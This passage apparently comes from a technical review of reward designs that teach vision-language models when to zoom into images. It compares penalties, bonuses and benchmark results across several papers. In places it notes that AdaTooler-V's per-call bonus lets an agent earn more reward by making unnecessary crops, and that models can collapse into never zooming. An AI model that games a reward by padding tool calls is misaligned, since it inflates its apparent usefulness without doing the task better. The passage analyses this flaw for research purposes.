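They keep the two advantages separate because a small penalty inside a single reward has little influence when some answers are right and others wrong. Peng and colleagues point out the opposite problem when every answer in a group is right: dividing by the standard deviation gives a tiny penalty as much effect as a large one, just as it amplified Pixel Reasoner's small bonus. A single blended reward can therefore penalize zooming too little on some questions and too much on others.

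Peng and colleagues also keep the correctness reward separate from the penalties for calls. They normalise only the correctness reward and apply no penalties when no rollout is right. The model can make at most six calls, and each one that fails their comparisons is penalised by 0.05, so the total penalty can't exceed 0.3 and a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Without the penalty, the model made 2.70 calls per V\* question instead of 1.78, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 73.1% instead of 76.1%. When they combined correctness and penalties in one normalised reward, calls fell to 0.78 and average accuracy to 64.5%, below the cold-start model. That version also lacked a safeguard against very small standard deviations, so combining the two may not be the only cause of the drop.

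### Checking whether a direct answer would do

*Adaptive Chain-of-Focus Reasoning via Dynamic Visual Search and Zooming for Efficient VLMs* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the penalty for zooming depend on the other rollouts for the same question. A correct direct answer earns a reward of 1. A correct answer after zooming earns 0.8 if at least one other rollout answered correctly without zooming, and 1 otherwise. The model can therefore earn full reward for a correct answer after zooming on a hard question, unless another rollout makes a lucky guess without zooming.

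Their cold start teaches the same distinction. It has 2,201 examples with a zoom and 2,294 without. Some questions appear at several image sizes, because a sign that needs a zoom in a small image may be legible in a larger one. The trained model made 2.5 zooms per V\* question with images shrunk to 224 pixels and about 0.5 at 2,560 pixels. However, the extra zooms helped little. At 224 pixels the model scored 39.3%, against 37.7% for the original Qwen2.5-VL. The tool apparently crops the shrunken image, so it can't restore the lost detail. The model had learned to zoom when it couldn't read something, whether or not a zoom would help.

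*Look Less, Reason More* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests during training whether each question needs a zoom. The model attempts each question 16 times. It must zoom in four attempts, cannot zoom in another four, and is free to choose in the remaining eight. If it is right more often when forced to zoom than when it cannot, the question counts as needing a zoom. The free attempts then earn extra reward for being right and for matching that classification, and lose the most when they do neither.

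The test's result changes as the model improves, but it is noisy because it relies on four attempts with zooming and four without. If the model is right half the time whether or not it zooms, the test will still favour zooming on 36% of questions. If all eight attempts fail, the question counts as not needing a zoom, so clumsy zooms are penalised just as they are under a flat penalty. The forced rollouts limit this harm because the model still practises using the tool in a quarter of all rollouts.

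*AdaTooler-V* instead uses fixed judgments from a larger model. The agent gets a bonus for tool calls on questions where tools helped that model and a penalty where they hurt its performance. The agent scores 89.8% on V\*. However, the bonus grows with each call up to the limit, so an agent that can read a sign from its first crop would get a larger bonus by making unnecessary crops.

In FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues are more cautious and reward a tool-free answer only once the model already answers that question fairly reliably without zooming.

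### Selective zooming or collapse

The table compares V\* results with and without each restraint. For Li and colleagues, the comparison is Pixel Reasoner, whose training data they used.

| Method | Tool use on V\* | V\* accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | zooming faded → 0.5 calls per question | 84.8% → 90.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 80.7% → 59.1% of questions | 84.3% → 85.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2.70 → 1.78 calls per question | 85.9% → 89.5% |
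| Zhao, Wang and Yang | 1.07 → 1.00 calls per question | 92.1% → 89.0% |

The first row makes the reward of Zhang and colleagues look better than it is. Their cold-start model already scored 89.5%, so the reward mainly prevented the collapse that rewarding only correctness and format had caused. Zhao, Wang and Yang tested the model on seven benchmarks, where it scored 59.7% with 0.52 calls per question before this reinforcement learning and 60.0% with 0.50 calls after it. Zhang and colleagues also report 75% fewer zooms than DeepEyes on V\*, using a figure of 2.0 zooms per question for DeepEyes. Peng and colleagues measured 0.91, which would make the reduction about 45%.

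A low call rate can mean that a model zooms selectively or that it has nearly stopped zooming. Yan and colleagues report a rate of 2%, down from 98% with ordinary GRPO. Kim, Tan and Kim's experiment had an equally low rate after collapse. Accuracy rose in both cases. On V\*, Metis scored 91.1%, compared with 88.7% for ordinary GRPO. However, it scored only 88.0% with a slightly smaller efficiency weight and 87.4% with a slightly larger one. The gains on HR-Bench 8K were more consistent, at 1.3 to 2.8 points for all three weights.

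Even a penalty applied only to right answers can make a model stop zooming entirely. When Zhao, Wang and Yang applied their method to the cold-start model of Zhang and colleagues, calls fell from 0.52 per question to zero. They suspect that the low starting rate was the cause. Lucky guesses could also have discouraged calls, as in the last row of the bakery table. Average accuracy still rose to 62.6%, so giving up the tool did not hurt the model's overall performance on these benchmarks. The risk is greater where targets are illegible without a zoom, and missed calls were already the most common problem among the persistent errors that Ma and colleagues examined.

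Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a model chooses well when to zoom. Their trained agent answered the same questions under three prompts. It averaged 72.4% on five benchmarks when it could not zoom, 72.5% when it had to, and 74.9% when it could choose, in which case it zoomed on 36% of questions. A model that chose at random should have scored about the same as under the two fixed rules. The agent also scored at least slightly higher on every benchmark when it could choose, which is good evidence that it had learned something about when a zoom helps.
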